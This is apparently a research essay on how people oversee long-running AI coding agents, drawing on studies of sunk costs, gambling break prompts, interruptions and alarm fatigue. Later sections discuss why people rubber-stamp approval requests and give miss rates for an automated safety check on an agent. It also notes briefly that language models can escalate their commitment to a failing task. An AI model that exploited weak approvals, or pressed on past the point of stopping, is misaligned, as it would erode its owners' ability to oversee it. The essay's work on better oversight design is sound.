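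Whether smaller portions make people consume less can depend on how they are served. In 2012, New York City tried to ban restaurants from selling sugary drinks in containers of more than 16 ounces. *Psychologically Informed Implementations of Sugary-Drink Portion Limits* (John et al., 2017) reports four experiments on two ways a restaurant might comply. Splitting a large drink into two cups made people buy less. Selling one smaller cup with free refills made them drink more, especially when a waiter brought the refills. The increase was smaller when people had to walk a few steps for a refill.

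A cup that a waiter keeps refilling is similar to the bottomless soup bowl, because the drinker gets more without having to fetch it. Likewise, an agent that announces the end of a three-hour stretch and then starts the next one by itself continues without the user having to ask.

### Which results other teams have repeated

Studies other than Cheema and Soman's have also found that people often consume less when something comes in parts. Liu and colleagues list a British experiment in which 80 students ate less when brownies were individually wrapped. They also list an observation from a technology company's kitchen, where employees took 58% fewer calories of M&M's at a time from small packs than from a bulk container. In *Smaller Food Item Sizes of Snack Foods Influence Reduced Portions*, Marchiori, Waroquier and Klein (2011) gave 33 people either whole or half-size candies. Both groups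 ate about the same number of pieces, so the half-size group took in fewer calories.

Effects in everyday life can be much smaller. When 166 British households received their wine in 500 ml bottles instead of 750 ml ones, they drank about 4% less over two weeks.

Dividing a fixed total gives mixed results. Of the 47 studies Liu and colleagues reviewed, 11 tested whether people ate or drank less overall from several small packs than from larger ones holding the same total. Six found that they did, and five found no significant difference. Results were more consistent when researchers reduced the total by offering one small pack instead of one large pack, with 12 of 15 studies finding lower actual or intended consumption. The reviewers rated 26 of the 47 studies, including both of Cheema and Soman's food experiments, as having a high risk of bias. None of the studies followed people over the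 medium or long term.

Several teams in different countries have found support for the paradox, although their studies differ in whom they count as weight-conscious. The evidence on coloured wrappers, decision times and savings envelopes comes only from Cheema and Soman. Those findings are the most relevant to attention and habituation, so the part of the theory that matters most for reflection points has the least independent support. The soft drink results also come from a single team, though its experiments were large.

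Research on cutting food up without packaging it has had similarly mixed results. Chandon and colleagues found that pieces look like more food when there are many of them, spread out, but that marking segments on an intact product doesn't reliably have this effect. Consistent with that, the printed stripes that Robertson and colleagues tested had no significant overall effect on how much people ate.

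### What a planned pause would need

People have to notice the division, and the white cookie wrappers suggest that even a physical barrier can become routine.

That makes variation useful. Changing the colour of a message every time would copy the cookie experiment literally, but people would probably get used to that too. It would be better for the messages to vary with the work. Instead of a fourth identical request to continue, the owner of the billing code would then have something new to consider, such as the half-cent problem that turns up at eleven.

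The hardest condition to meet is that people must already want to hold back. The women with the chocolates didn't want to overeat, and the Indian labourers wanted to save for their children. Households with two savings envelopes saved more when the envelopes carried photographs of those children (450 rupees compared with 377), but the photographs made no significant difference to households with one envelope. The owner of the migration has no comparable reason to hold back, because they want it finished and the agent does the work. They may have a limit in mind, though, such as the most they would spend on it. If they wrote that limit down at eight in the morning, they would have a reason to hold back at a later pause.

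## When people are asked whether to continue, do they reconsider?

A limit written down at eight in the morning works only if the owner of the billing code is willing to stop when the pause comes at one o'clock, with five hours of work to lose. The most direct tests of such pauses come from gambling sites, where very few people stop when a message asks whether they want to continue. Setting limits beforehand and giving the decision to someone else look more promising, although much of that evidence comes from laboratory exercises.

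### Money already spent

Escalation of commitment means investing more in a failing course of action because of what one has already invested. In a 1976 experiment by Barry Staw, participants made a hypothetical investment, learned how it had turned out and decided whether to invest again. Those who learned it had done badly were more likely to invest more. One proposed cause is the sunk-cost effect, in which unrecoverable money, time or effort still influences the next decision.

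Continuing can be the right choice even when the project should never have started. Suppose each of the sixty files in the billing migration costs $5 to convert, and the finished migration is worth $200 to the company. Starting was a bad idea, because the whole job costs $300. But once the agent has converted 25 files, the other 35 cost only $175, so finishing is worthwhile. The $125 already spent shouldn't affect the decision. If the finance department has meanwhile decided to buy a billing service, the finished migration is worth nothing, and the owner should stop whether the agent has converted 25 files or 59.

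Roth, Robbert and Straus (2014), in *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making*, pooled 100 effect sizes from research on how money already spent affects decisions. The average effect was d = 0.50. It was 0.58 for decisions about using something already paid for, such as a theatre ticket, and 0.44 for decisions about putting more into a project, but this difference could be due to chance. Familiarity with economics made no significant difference. In project decisions, the effect was stronger when more time had passed since the earlier investment, which is a concern for agent runs that last for days.

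The results behind these averages vary widely, and some newer experiments have found much smaller effects. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Ichiba and Stalinski (2025), in *To the Depths of the Sunk Cost*, sold 1,806 people online a ticket to a paid counting task. Buyers knew the possible prices but learned only afterwards whether they had paid $0.50, $1.50 or $2.50. Paying $2 more kept them at the task only about a minute longer, compared with an average of about 14 minutes. The study was preregistered, and the effect was 0.09 standard deviations, on the edge of statistical significance.

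This was a decision about using something already paid for, so it doesn't directly challenge the figure for projects, but other studies do. In *Sunk cost in investment decisions*, Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2020) had participants make an investment and then decide whether to add to it, and found no standard sunk-cost bias. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers reported a failed replication of Staw's experiment in 2021. Imaginary scenarios don't easily explain the older results, because Roth and colleagues found larger effects on project decisions outside scenario experiments than in them. Sunk costs probably do make people more likely to continue, though perhaps by less than the older average suggests.

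Effort may matter as well as money. In *Throwing good effort after bad* (Bogdanov, Devine and colleagues, 2026), 36 people in a laboratory and 89 online solved arithmetic problems to advance imaginary projects. Some projects then required another problem, which participants could solve or abandon the project. In the two experiments, 84% and 92% of participants were more willing to take on a problem if they had already solved one for the same project.

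Selection could explain part of this. People reached the second problem only if they had agreed to do the first, so they may already have been more willing to do arithmetic at that moment. The experiments also can't fully separate effort from time. If past effort does influence people this way, an owner who has spent the morning on other things should feel it less than an engineer who has done the migration by hand.

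### The pull of unfinished work

People may also continue simply because a task is unfinished. Two studies from the 1920s, both inspired by the psychologist Kurt Lewin, looked at interrupted tasks. Bluma Zeigarnik reported that people remember them better than completed ones, and Maria Ovsiankina reported that people tend to return to them without being told to.

Only Ovsiankina's claim, that people tend to resume interrupted tasks, has held up. In their 2025 meta-analysis, *Interruption, recall and resumption*, Ghibellini and Meier found that people resumed interrupted tasks about 67% of the time across 21 publications. They found no memory advantage for interrupted tasks, with people recalling 0.99 of them for every completed one, averaged over 38 publications.

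The 67% resumption rate is hard to interpret. Ghibellini and Meier compare it with a chance rate of 50%, but there is no particular reason to think that people who felt no pull to resume would do so half the time. Some participants may have resumed because they had little else to do. The rate also ranged from 36% to 100% across publications.

One of the included studies resembles a pause in an agent's run. Birk and colleagues (2020) interrupted people playing an online tile-matching game with a message that blamed a network problem and told them to wait 60 seconds. Players could dismiss the message, and about 74% resumed the game. Payment can weaken the tendency to resume. In an experiment by McGraw and Fiala (1982), people who knew they would be paid for taking part were less likely to return to an unfinished puzzle.

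### Asking gamblers to stop

The simplest field test of a continue-or-stop question comes from a German-language gambling site. After 1,000 slot games in a row, roughly an hour's play, a message told players how many games they had played and paused the game until they chose to continue or stop. Auer and Griffiths (2015), in *Testing normative and self-appraisal feedback in an online slot-machine pop-up*, found that 75 of 11,232 sessions (0.67%) ended at the message.

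Hardly anyone stops at exactly 1,000 games without the message, so it did have an effect. In an earlier study of the same kind of message, the number of sessions ending at that point rose from 5 to 45 after the operator introduced it. But players continued in about 149 of every 150 sessions. Of the 71 players who stopped, 59 ignored the message on at least one other occasion. A fuller message, which added that few people play for so long and that a break often helps, roughly doubled the share of sessions that ended, to 1.4%. Auer and Griffiths compared the months before and after the change rather than random groups, so something else could have contributed to the increase.

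Forcing people to wait has a larger effect on how long they stay away. *The Effect of Mandatory Play Breaks on Subsequent Gambling Behavior* (Hopfgartner, Auer and colleagues, 2021) describes a randomised experiment with 21,129 customers of Norsk Tipping, Norway's national gambling operator. After an hour of continuous play, the site imposed a break of 90 seconds, 5 minutes or 15 minutes. Players who had to wait 15 minutes stayed away for disproportionately longer than those with shorter breaks, but they bet as much as the others when they came back. Telling people how much they had won or lost in the past day made no further difference.

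A longer wait gives people time to find something else to do, which isn't the same as reconsidering. The unchanged bets fit that explanation, and so does a further analysis of the experiment. *Cooling Off and the Effects of Mandatory Breaks in Online Gambling* (Hopfgartner, Auer and colleagues, 2023) found that most of the effect disappeared once everyone went back to 90-second breaks. The rest persisted mainly among players who had sat through many long breaks.

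Breaks can also make people want to continue more. In *Breaks in Play* (Blaszczynski, Cowley and colleagues, 2015), 141 students played blackjack on a computer for 15 minutes. Some then read about Leonardo da Vinci for three or eight minutes before playing again, while others had no break. Craving to play averaged 30.1 out of 100 after the short break and 38.8 after the long one, both significantly higher than among students without a break. Irritation at the interruption statistically accounted for more than half of the effect. After another 15 minutes of play, the groups no longer differed in how much they wanted to continue. The students had no chance to quit during the break, so the experiment didn't test whether a break changes the decision to continue.

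Evidence that breaks raise actual spending is weaker. Auer, Hopfgartner and Griffiths (2019), in *The effects of a mandatory play break on subsequent gambling*, studied 7,190 players of Norwegian gambling terminals that stopped for 90 seconds after an hour. *The Effect of a Mandatory Play Break on Subsequent Gambling Behavior*, a later study of British casino players, reports that the Norwegian stop had no significant effect on the next session. Over the following 24 hours, however, the interrupted players spent more than similar players who had stopped by themselves just before the hour. Those who stopped by themselves may have been less keen to gamble that day.

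Gambling studies differ on whether messages shown to players reduce gambling. *The Effects of Responsible Gambling Pop-Up Messages on Gambling Behaviors and Cognitions*, a meta-analysis by Bjørseth, Simensen and colleagues (2021), found moderate average effects. A later review, *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour*, calls the evidence on generic messages mixed and describes one study in which negative and self-evaluative messages were associated with more gambling. In another study it covers, players who saw warnings while winning made the fewest spins, but those who saw them while losing didn't cut back.

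A laboratory experiment on losing streaks, *Effect of within-session breaks in play on responsible gambling behaviour*, found that three-minute breaks made people slower to place each bet but had no significant overall effect on how long they kept betting.

### Autoplay and screen-time reminders

Streaming services that play the next episode automatically create the opposite situation, because viewers have to act to stop. Schaffner and colleagues (2025), in *An Experimental Study of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay on Watching Behaviors*, had American Netflix users turn autoplay off. The 76 participants watched less per day on average and had shorter sessions. The study was small and used volunteers, but it tested the feature in their ordinary viewing. Turning autoplay off also didn't require a persuasive message, since an episode ending without another starting is itself a cue to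 stop.

A wait before a video can make people leave too. In a second experiment, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues used a browser extension to vary how soon people could skip the advertisement before a YouTube video. Across 11,328 videos, people were 5.2 percentage points more likely to leave before the video began when they had to wait ten seconds than when they could skip at once. The researchers tested whether people who sat through a longer advertisement would watch more of the video to make the wait worthwhile, but found no overall effect on viewing time.

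Phone apps that interrupt a habit have had larger effects, at least among people who want the interruption. *Directing smartphone use through the self-nudge app one sec* (Grüning, Riedel and Lorenz-Spreen, 2023) studied 280 people using an app that makes them wait briefly when they try to open apps such as Instagram, then asks whether they still want to. They decided not to 36% of the time. By the sixth week, they tried to open those apps 37% less often than in the first week.

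In a separate online experiment with 500 people, the team tested the parts of this pause individually. Offering a way to back out reduced viewing the most, and the delay also helped, but a message encouraging people to deliberate had no effect. A thoughtful paragraph at a reflection point may therefore not be enough to make people reconsider.

The gap between the 36% on phones and the 0.67% on the gambling site probably has several causes. People chose to install the phone app, presumably because they wanted to use social media less. The app also interrupted them before they started, whereas the gamblers had been playing for an hour.

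Reminders that people didn't ask for can have very little effect. *TikTok executives know about app's effect on teens* (NPR, 2024) describes internal documents about a tool that prompts teenagers after 60 minutes of use. In TikTok's tests, average daily use fell from about 108.5 minutes to 107. By contrast, in *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song gave some of roughly 2,000 American phone users an app for setting their own daily limits. Over 12 weeks, access to it reduced their use of the apps studied by 22 minutes a day, or 16%.

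### What gets failing projects stopped

Setting their own limit in advance also helps gamblers. Auer and Griffiths describe a laboratory study in which 72 gambling machine players each chose a spending limit before they began. Half saw a message when they reached their limit, and those players were more likely to keep to it. Unlike a general question about continuing, the message could refer to something the player had already decided.

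Research on business decisions has found similar results. In *Deescalation Strategies*, Simonson and Staw (1992) had participants divide a marketing budget between products after an earlier choice had gone badly. People put less into the losing product if they had set minimum targets beforehand, below which they would change course. They also put less into it if they were judged on how they made the decision rather than on how it turned out. In *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997) gave managers a simulated product launch that was failing. The launch was less likely to continue if managers had committed to a stopping rule in advance, or if a new person made the decision.

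However, a budget has to be a real limit. Roth and colleagues cite a study by Garland (1990) in which people became steadily more willing to fund a project as more of its budget was spent. A project that has used most of its budget is usually nearer completion, so some of this willingness may be sensible, as with the last 35 files of the migration. But an owner who sets aside $300 could also come to see it as the amount the agent should spend.

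The best-known field evidence on changing the decision-maker is *Escalation at the Credit Window* (Staw, Barsade and Koput, 1997), which followed 132 California banks over nine years. When senior managers left, banks were more likely to recognise bad loans and write them off. The people who had approved the loans may have been reluctant to admit that the loans had gone bad. Banks in trouble also tend to replace their managers, so the study can't show that the new managers caused the change, but the result is consistent with the laboratory work.

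Many companies review a project between stages and release money for the next stage only if it passes. Sunk-cost research gives a reason not to rely on the review alone. In the typical project experiment, a person makes an initial investment, receives new information and decides whether to invest more, much like at a stage review. Roth and colleagues found an average sunk-cost effect of 0.44 in this setting. A review gives people a chance to stop, but they still need a standard to judge the project against, or someone who didn't start the project to judge it.

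### From gamblers to the owner of an agent

The gambling figure of fewer than one stop in a hundred is a poor guide to how often owners will stop a run, because gamblers enjoy playing and stopping means giving up what they came for. The owner of the billing code wants converted files and gets no pleasure from having the agent at work. For the same reason, a pause is unlikely to cause a craving like the one the students had for blackjack.

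The irritation behind that craving could still carry over, because the pause interrupts whatever the owner is doing. The pull of unfinished work could carry over too, but it would draw the owner back to their own interrupted report or meeting, and the quickest way back is to press "continue". This is an inference from the resumption studies, which didn't involve supervising anyone else's work.

The effect of sunk costs is harder to judge. The owner has put in little effort, so the effect Bogdanov and colleagues found should be weak. The company has spent money, though, and the owner can see 25 finished files that would go to waste. *Behavioral Evidence for Waste-Free, Personal and Interpersonal, Sunk Cost Effects* notes that recent studies suggest people also persist because of what others have invested. If that extends to an agent's work, the agent's five hours could make the owner more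 inclined to continue. The owner also chose the migration and may have had to argue for it, and a wish to justify earlier decisions is a commonly proposed cause of escalation.

The results on phone use probably transfer least well. People who install an app to interrupt themselves already want to cut back, but the research on partitioning suggested that the owner may not. The teenagers on TikTok hadn't asked for a reminder, so they may be the better comparison.

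The autoplay result seems more likely to apply to agents, because it depends on what happens when people do nothing, not on whether they want to cut down. An agent that stops after five hours unless someone restarts it would work like Netflix with autoplay off. But the slot-machine message also required people to act, and more than 99% of sessions continued anyway. Holding the work until someone answers therefore ensures a response, but that person may just click to continue without reconsidering.

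Limits set in advance are the remedy most likely to carry over to agent work. They worked for people spending their own time and for people managing a budget, and they suit a job whose progress and cost the harness can measure. At eight in the morning, the owner could write, "Stop if this has cost $150 and fewer than 25 files pass their tests." At one o'clock, the owner would then judge the run by a standard they chose before there was any work to lose.

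Giving the decision to a colleague who didn't start the migration should also help, for the same reason as in the product-launch experiment. But it takes more time, because the colleague has to learn enough about the job to judge it. Using another AI agent would take less of people's time, but language models can also escalate their commitment. The owner will probably have to decide for most runs, and it would make sense to ask a colleague only about runs that are expensive or have already missed a limit.

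## What does an interruption cost the person who is asked?

When the agent pauses at one o'clock and asks whether to continue, the owner of the billing code is halfway through next year's budget. Pressing a button to answer takes seconds, but even very short interruptions can make people lose their place, and frequent ones may raise stress. The owner also has to find out what the agent has been doing for five hours before answering. The timing of the question seems to affect how much of a burden the interruption is, and software can control that timing.

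### The stages of an interruption

The interruption cost is the time, errors and strain that a break causes in someone's own work. It builds up in stages:

1. The alert: a message appears, and the owner notices it in the middle of a sentence.
2. The switch: the owner leaves the budget, perhaps after making a quick note, and opens the message.
3. The interrupting task: the owner works out what the agent has done, makes a decision and answers.
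4. The resumption lag, which is the delay before the first step of the old task: the owner rereads the last few lines of the budget and tries to remember what came next.
5. The errors afterwards: the owner forgets a cost they had meant to add, or adds it twice.

Timing how long people take to answer captures only the third stage.

### Losing one's place

*Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought* (Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick, 2014) tested how short an interruption can be and still do harm. In the experiment, 300 students repeated seven steps in a fixed order, spelled out by the word UNRAVEL. Each step was a simple choice about characters on the screen, such as whether one was red or yellow (the R step), and the students had to remember which step came next. About every six steps, a box appeared, and they had to type a few characters into it before resuming where they had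 left off.

Typing four characters took 4.4 seconds on average. Immediately afterwards, students did the wrong step 5.8% of the time, compared with 1.8% on later steps. When they typed only two characters, which took 2.8 seconds, the rates were 4.3% and 2.0%. The longer interruptions therefore caused about one extra error for every 25 interruptions.

The harm was limited. Students who chose the right step performed it as accurately as usual, and the extra errors were gone by the second step. Students took about 0.3 seconds longer on the first step after the longer interruptions, but were not measurably slower after the shorter ones.

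Altmann and colleagues note that earlier studies usually found the opposite, a longer delay but no more errors. They suggest that people in many of those studies had more on their screens to help them find their place. The owner's budget also stays on the screen, so the owner is probably more likely to lose time than to make mistakes. Errors are a bigger risk in work that leaves no visible trace of progress, such as mental arithmetic.

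Pressing "continue" without reading the message probably takes the owner about as long as typing four characters, so a request for approval can interrupt their work without producing any reflection.

### Speed and stress

Interruptions don't always slow people down. In *The Cost of Interrupted Work* (Mark, Gudith and Klocke, 2008), 48 people, mostly German university students, played a human resources manager answering a batch of emails. In two of the three rounds, a "supervisor" phoned or messaged them with a question every two minutes.

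Participants spent less time on the emails in the two interrupted rounds, 20.3 and 20.6 minutes compared with 22.8 in the uninterrupted round, not counting time spent on the interruptions. Their emails were slightly shorter but had no more errors. However, their average stress rose from 6.9 to over 9 on a 20-point scale, and they reported more frustration, time pressure and effort. Mark and colleagues think people hurry to make up for the time they expect to lose. Questions on the same topic as the emails were no less disruptive than questions about the company party.

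The rounds were short and the emails simple, so people may not be able to keep up that pace all day, or hurry through a budget without mistakes. The evidence on stress is also mixed. The working paper *Single And Multiple Interruptions Increase Task Performance Time* (2010) reports longer task times but no effect on stress, pressure or flow. *The effect of interruption on the decision-making process* reports an experiment in which interrupting people during a decision did not make their choices worse overall.

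Reflection points would also come much less often than the supervisor's questions. Even if three agents together reached a dozen in an eight-hour day, they would interrupt the person only once every 40 minutes on average. The stress result seems more relevant to people whose agents ask permission for individual actions.

### Where the 23 minutes come from

According to a popular claim, interruptions do much more harm than this, and people need 23 minutes and 15 seconds to regain their focus after one. NZ Skeptics' *23 Minutes to regain focus* (2023) notes that many websites repeat the claim. The figure comes from a field study, not from *The Cost of Interrupted Work*. In the field study, Gloria Mark, a professor at the University of California, Irvine, and other researchers followed 36 office workers for about three days each and timed everything they did.

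Mark reported in a set of slides, *The Challenges of Multitasking* (2008), that people resumed 81.9% of interrupted work on the same day, after an average of 23 minutes and 15 seconds. They worked on about two other things in the meantime. The average doesn't include any time they needed to concentrate again after returning to the task. People caused about 44% of the interruptions themselves, for instance by leaving their cubicles.

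Mark described the figure correctly in a Gallup interview, *Too Many Interruptions at Work?*. So did a Quartz article relayed in UC Irvine's *Neuroscientists say multitasking literally drains the energy reserves of your brain* (2016). But a Forbes article relayed in UC Irvine's *Brain-Based Tips For Sharpening Your Focus* wrongly described it as the time people need "to fully regain focus".

The correct version still matters for agents because it suggests that one interruption often leads to another. Someone who stops working on a budget to answer an agent may then read their email and help a colleague before returning to it. Nearly a fifth of the interrupted work was not resumed the same day.

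### Between tasks or in the middle of one

In the mid-2000s, Brian Bailey, Shamsi Iqbal and Piotr Adamczyk studied how the timing of an interruption changes its effects. They found that mental workload falls at the boundary between one part of a task and the next. People have less to hold in mind at that point, so an interruption should disrupt them less. *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (Kuo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) draws on this work.

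Kuo and colleagues looked for the same pattern with an AI assistant that offers help unasked. They added one to JetBrains's code editor, Fleet, and recorded 229 offers over five days of ordinary work by professional developers. Developers took up 52% of the offers that came after a commit, which records a finished piece of work in the project's history, and 46% of those that came when they had given the AI an ambiguous request. When they had just rejected one of the AI's edits, they took up only 31% and dismissed 62%.

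Timing may explain only part of this gap. Someone who has just rejected one AI suggestion has a reason not to want another, regardless of timing. The offers also differed in content, since the ones made after a commit were to review finished code. The number of computers running the assistant fell from 18 to 8 during the study, although the pattern stayed much the same from day to day.

The study's other main result has a similar problem. Developers took an average of 45 seconds to respond to code offered unprompted, compared with 101 seconds when they had asked for help. Kuo and colleagues link the difference to good timing. However, 42% of the requested answers contained example code, which takes more effort to adapt, compared with 15% of the unprompted ones. Most of the rest were changes that developers could apply directly.

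Pu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Assistance or Disruption?*, gave 18 programmers short tasks and three versions of an assistant. One version helped only when asked, while the other two also offered help after certain events, such as the programmer running the program. Of 398 unprompted offers, 53% led the programmer to engage, 35% got no response and 12% were disruptive. Programmers rated the version that helped only when asked 1.6 out of 7 for disruption and the other two 3.8 and 4.6, but the tasks took about the same time with all three.

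Offers made at most boundaries worked well. Programmers engaged with two-thirds of the offers that came after they had run their program. But they ignored about half of the offers made at another boundary, when they had finished a block of code. Good timing wasn't enough there, because many of the messages just acknowledged that the block was complete and asked whether the programmer needed anything else.

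The assistant also offered help when programmers had been inactive for a while, on the theory that their mental workload would be low. This worked badly because long pauses usually meant they were thinking hard about a problem. An agent that waits for its owner to stop typing could make the same mistake.

Disruptions weren't unusually frequent while people were writing planned code. Pu and colleagues emphasise that this stage had the largest share of disruptions, 33%, but it also had 38% of all interactions. Disruptions were clearly less frequent during debugging, which had 26% of interactions and only 7% of disruptions. A programmer whose code has just failed has an obvious problem and often wants help with it.

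Both studies are small, and neither tested the same message at randomly chosen moments. They support waiting for a boundary, but they don't show how much waiting helps.

### Catching up on the agent's work

The developers in these studies were writing the code themselves, so they already knew most of what the assistant's messages were about. The owner of the billing code has to learn which files the agent changed, what it tried and why.

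An agent's owner can't realistically read everything it writes. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements in which coding agents wrote 34 to 47 tokens a second, while adults read about 5. At those speeds, five hours of continuous output would take 32 to 44 hours to read, roughly a working week. Agents spend some of their time waiting for tests to finish, and much of what they write isn't worth reading, but the owner still has to find the parts that matter.

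Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 83% said the agents reduced their workload. Yet 59% found it very or extremely demanding to understand and review code they hadn't written, and 58% found it that demanding to track changes across files, sessions or agents. These were the two most demanding activities, and a reflection point requires both. Half of the developers both reported a lighter workload and rated at least five of ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding. These figures are based on opinions rather than measurements, and the sample wasn't representative.

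Supervising several runs makes catching up harder. Long and colleagues interviewed 14 people who often run coding agents in parallel, most commonly three at a time. One could no longer remember what they had told an agent by the time they came back to it from another. Some discovered that an agent had been waiting on a question they hadn't seen. Another, who ran five or six at once, described "pretty much always answering questions from the machine". When several agents are running, a question from one can interrupt the owner while they are still catching up on another's work, and they then have to resume that as well.

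Long and colleagues built a dashboard that shows which agents need an answer and keeps short summaries of each agent's work. In a test with 16 developers on short tasks, the dashboard raised their task completion rate by 63%, and they reported less switching and less effort keeping track. But they didn't feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents. The dashboard saves people from searching for the agent that is waiting, but they still have to understand its work before they can give a good answer. The developers were only supervising agents, so the test didn't measure how an alert affects someone busy with unrelated work, such as a budget.

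### The agent's breaks and the owner's breaks

A commit was a good time to interrupt the developers in the Fleet study because they had just finished something themselves. When an agent makes a commit, only the agent has reached a stopping point. It may finish its twenty-fifth file at 12:50, while the owner is adding up salaries, and be in the middle of another file at 1:30, when the owner reaches a good stopping point. Their stopping points will seldom coincide unless someone arranges it.

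Advice about agents can easily overlook how an interruption affects the person asked. In *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026) suggest that an AI system on a long task could check in when it meets an ambiguity or reaches a milestone. Stopping at a milestone is sensible because the code is more likely to work and the owner has something complete to judge, but the owner may still be busy when the agent gets there.

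The agent could prepare its question and save its state at a break in its own work, and the software could hold the question until the next break in the owner's work.

Office workers already do something similar. In the Gallup interview, Mark said that workers who sit close together can hear when a colleague reaches a natural break, and then come over one after another. These workers were interrupted more often than people whose collaborators sat far away, but they worked for longer stretches before switching.

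Software has to rely on cruder signals, such as the end of a meeting in the owner's calendar or a commit the owner makes to their code. The best signal may be that the owner has opened the agent's window, because they have already left their other work.

The owner can also choose in advance when to be interrupted. Petridis and colleagues asked 16 professionals to write instructions for a long project. One of them told the AI to check in at least once a day with what it had learned, where it was stuck and what it planned to do next. That person also wanted it to ask immediately whenever it was uncertain. If the agent is often uncertain, that exception could bring back most of the interruptions.

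### Holding questions and grouping them

An agent should interrupt someone when waiting would do more harm than the interruption. If it is about to make an irreversible change to the invoices table, it should ask straight away. A question about how to round half-cents can wait until lunch if the agent has other files to work on. If every remaining file depends on the answer, holding the question leaves the agent idle or makes it guess.

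Questions that can wait can also be asked together, and how much time this saves depends on how many runs they come from. As an invented example with four questions, suppose the owner is working on a budget and needs three minutes to leave it and get back into it, five to catch up on each run, and one to make each decision.

| How the questions arrive | Calculation | Owner's time |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 4 × (3 + 5 + 1) | 36 minutes |
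| Together, from four different runs | 3 + 4 × (5 + 1) | 27 minutes |
| Together, from the same run | 3 + 5 + 4 × 1 | 12 minutes |

The first figure is a little high if all the questions concern one run, because the owner would remember something from the previous question. Even so, grouping helps most within a single run, where the owner has to catch up only once. Across several runs, it reduces only the switching. Software that collects questions from many agents should sort them by run rather than by time of arrival, so the owner doesn't have to catch up on the same run twice.

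When an agent groups its questions, it should first ask whether the run should continue at all. If finance has decided to buy a billing service, for example, the owner can stop the migration at that question without having to consider how to round half-cents.

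## Why do people stop reading frequent alerts and approval requests?

Grouping questions saves the owner's time, but achieves little if the owner clicks through without reading them. Hospitals have struggled for decades with alarm fatigue, the decline in people's response to alerts when most alerts need no action. Approval fatigue is the same decline in people whose agents repeatedly ask them to approve actions. Despite the name, tiredness is only one reason people can miss a warning. They may also have stopped noticing alerts, decided that alerts aren't worth reading, or looked and failed to see something rare.

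### Habituation

People could stop noticing a prompt that looks the same every time, as with the white cookie wrappers. They can become habituated in this way without judging whether the alert is useful. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and becoming less careful over time. Repeated approval may therefore reflect habit rather than growing trust.

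### Discounting a signal that is usually false

People may also notice every alert and sensibly decide to ignore most of them. How sensible this is depends on the base rate, meaning how common real danger is to begin with. Let *p* be the share of actions that are dangerous, *s* the share of dangerous actions that trigger an alert, and *f* the share of harmless actions that trigger one. The share of alerts that are real is then:

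*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) gives values of *s* and *f* for an automated check on its coding agent. A fast first filter flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. With a slower second stage added, the check flagged 0.4% of harmless actions but missed 17% of dangerous ones. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous (an invented figure) and a person has to review every alert.

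| What the person reviews | Alerts per 10,000 actions | Dangerous actions among them | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 10,000 | 10 | 0.1% |
| Actions the first filter flags | about 858 | about 9 | 1.1% |
| Actions the full check flags | about 48 | about 8 | 17% |

Even with a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, about five in six of the full check's alerts would be false, because harmless actions are so much more common than harmful ones.

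At ten seconds per action, reviewing all 10,000 would take about 28 hours, or nearly three hours for each dangerous action. Skipping the review makes sense if a dangerous action would take an hour to undo, but not if it would delete the table of invoices. But people learn from their own experience how often alerts are false, and that experience may not include the rare disaster.

### Missing what is rare

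Someone who reads every alert can still miss the dangerous one. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for tools on screens cluttered with other objects, a task similar to screening baggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the screens contained one, but 30% when only one screen in a hundred did. They had become used to finding nothing and gave up searching too soon.

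Some of these misses are probably reflexive key presses. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007), people could correct their last answer, and most of the extra misses disappeared. An agent's owner often can't correct an approval because the command runs immediately.

Tiredness can make this worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models tiredness by treating attention as a limited budget, and each request uses part of it.

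### Alarms at the bedside

*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) reports on every monitor alarm in five American intensive care units over 31 days. The monitors produced more than 2.5 million alarms for 461 patients. Audible alarms averaged 187 per bed per day. The researchers checked 12,671 alarms that signaled abnormal heart rhythms and found that 89% were false.

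An alarm can be accurate and still need no action, for instance when a child's oxygen level dips for a few seconds. Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*. No action was needed for 87% of alarms about patients' condition in intensive care and 99% on the ordinary ward. The more such alarms a patient had set off in the previous two hours, the longer nurses took to respond to the next one.

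A larger study from the same hospital suggests that nurses were partly judging which alarms mattered. In *Video Analysis of Factors Associated With Response Time to Physiologic Monitor Alarms* (2017), Bonafide, Localio and colleagues found that only 50 of 11,745 alarms needed action. The typical response time was 10.4 minutes, but nurses responded to alarms for lethal heart rhythms in 1.2 minutes. They also responded about twice as fast when one of the patient's earlier alarms had needed action. Nurses with less than a year's experience responded in 4.4 minutes, compared with 8.8 for their colleagues, perhaps because they had heard fewer false alarms.

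Nurses' response times to alarms also rose from about 6 minutes in the second hour of a shift to 14 in the eighth, possibly because they were tired or had become used to the alarms. Both studies only observed nurses at work, so a busy ward could have caused some of the alarms and some of the delay.

### Drug warnings and repeated reminders

Hospital software also warns doctors when a prescription may be unsafe. In a 2006 review, *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues found that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of safety alerts, depending on the study.

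Many of those overrides are correct. *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients* (Nanji, Slight and colleagues, 2014) covers 157,483 alerts, of which doctors overrode just over half. Reviewers judged about 53% of a sample of these overrides to be appropriate. The appropriate share was 92% for allergy warnings but 12% for advice about patients with poor kidney function. A high override or approval rate therefore doesn't by itself show that people have stopped reading.

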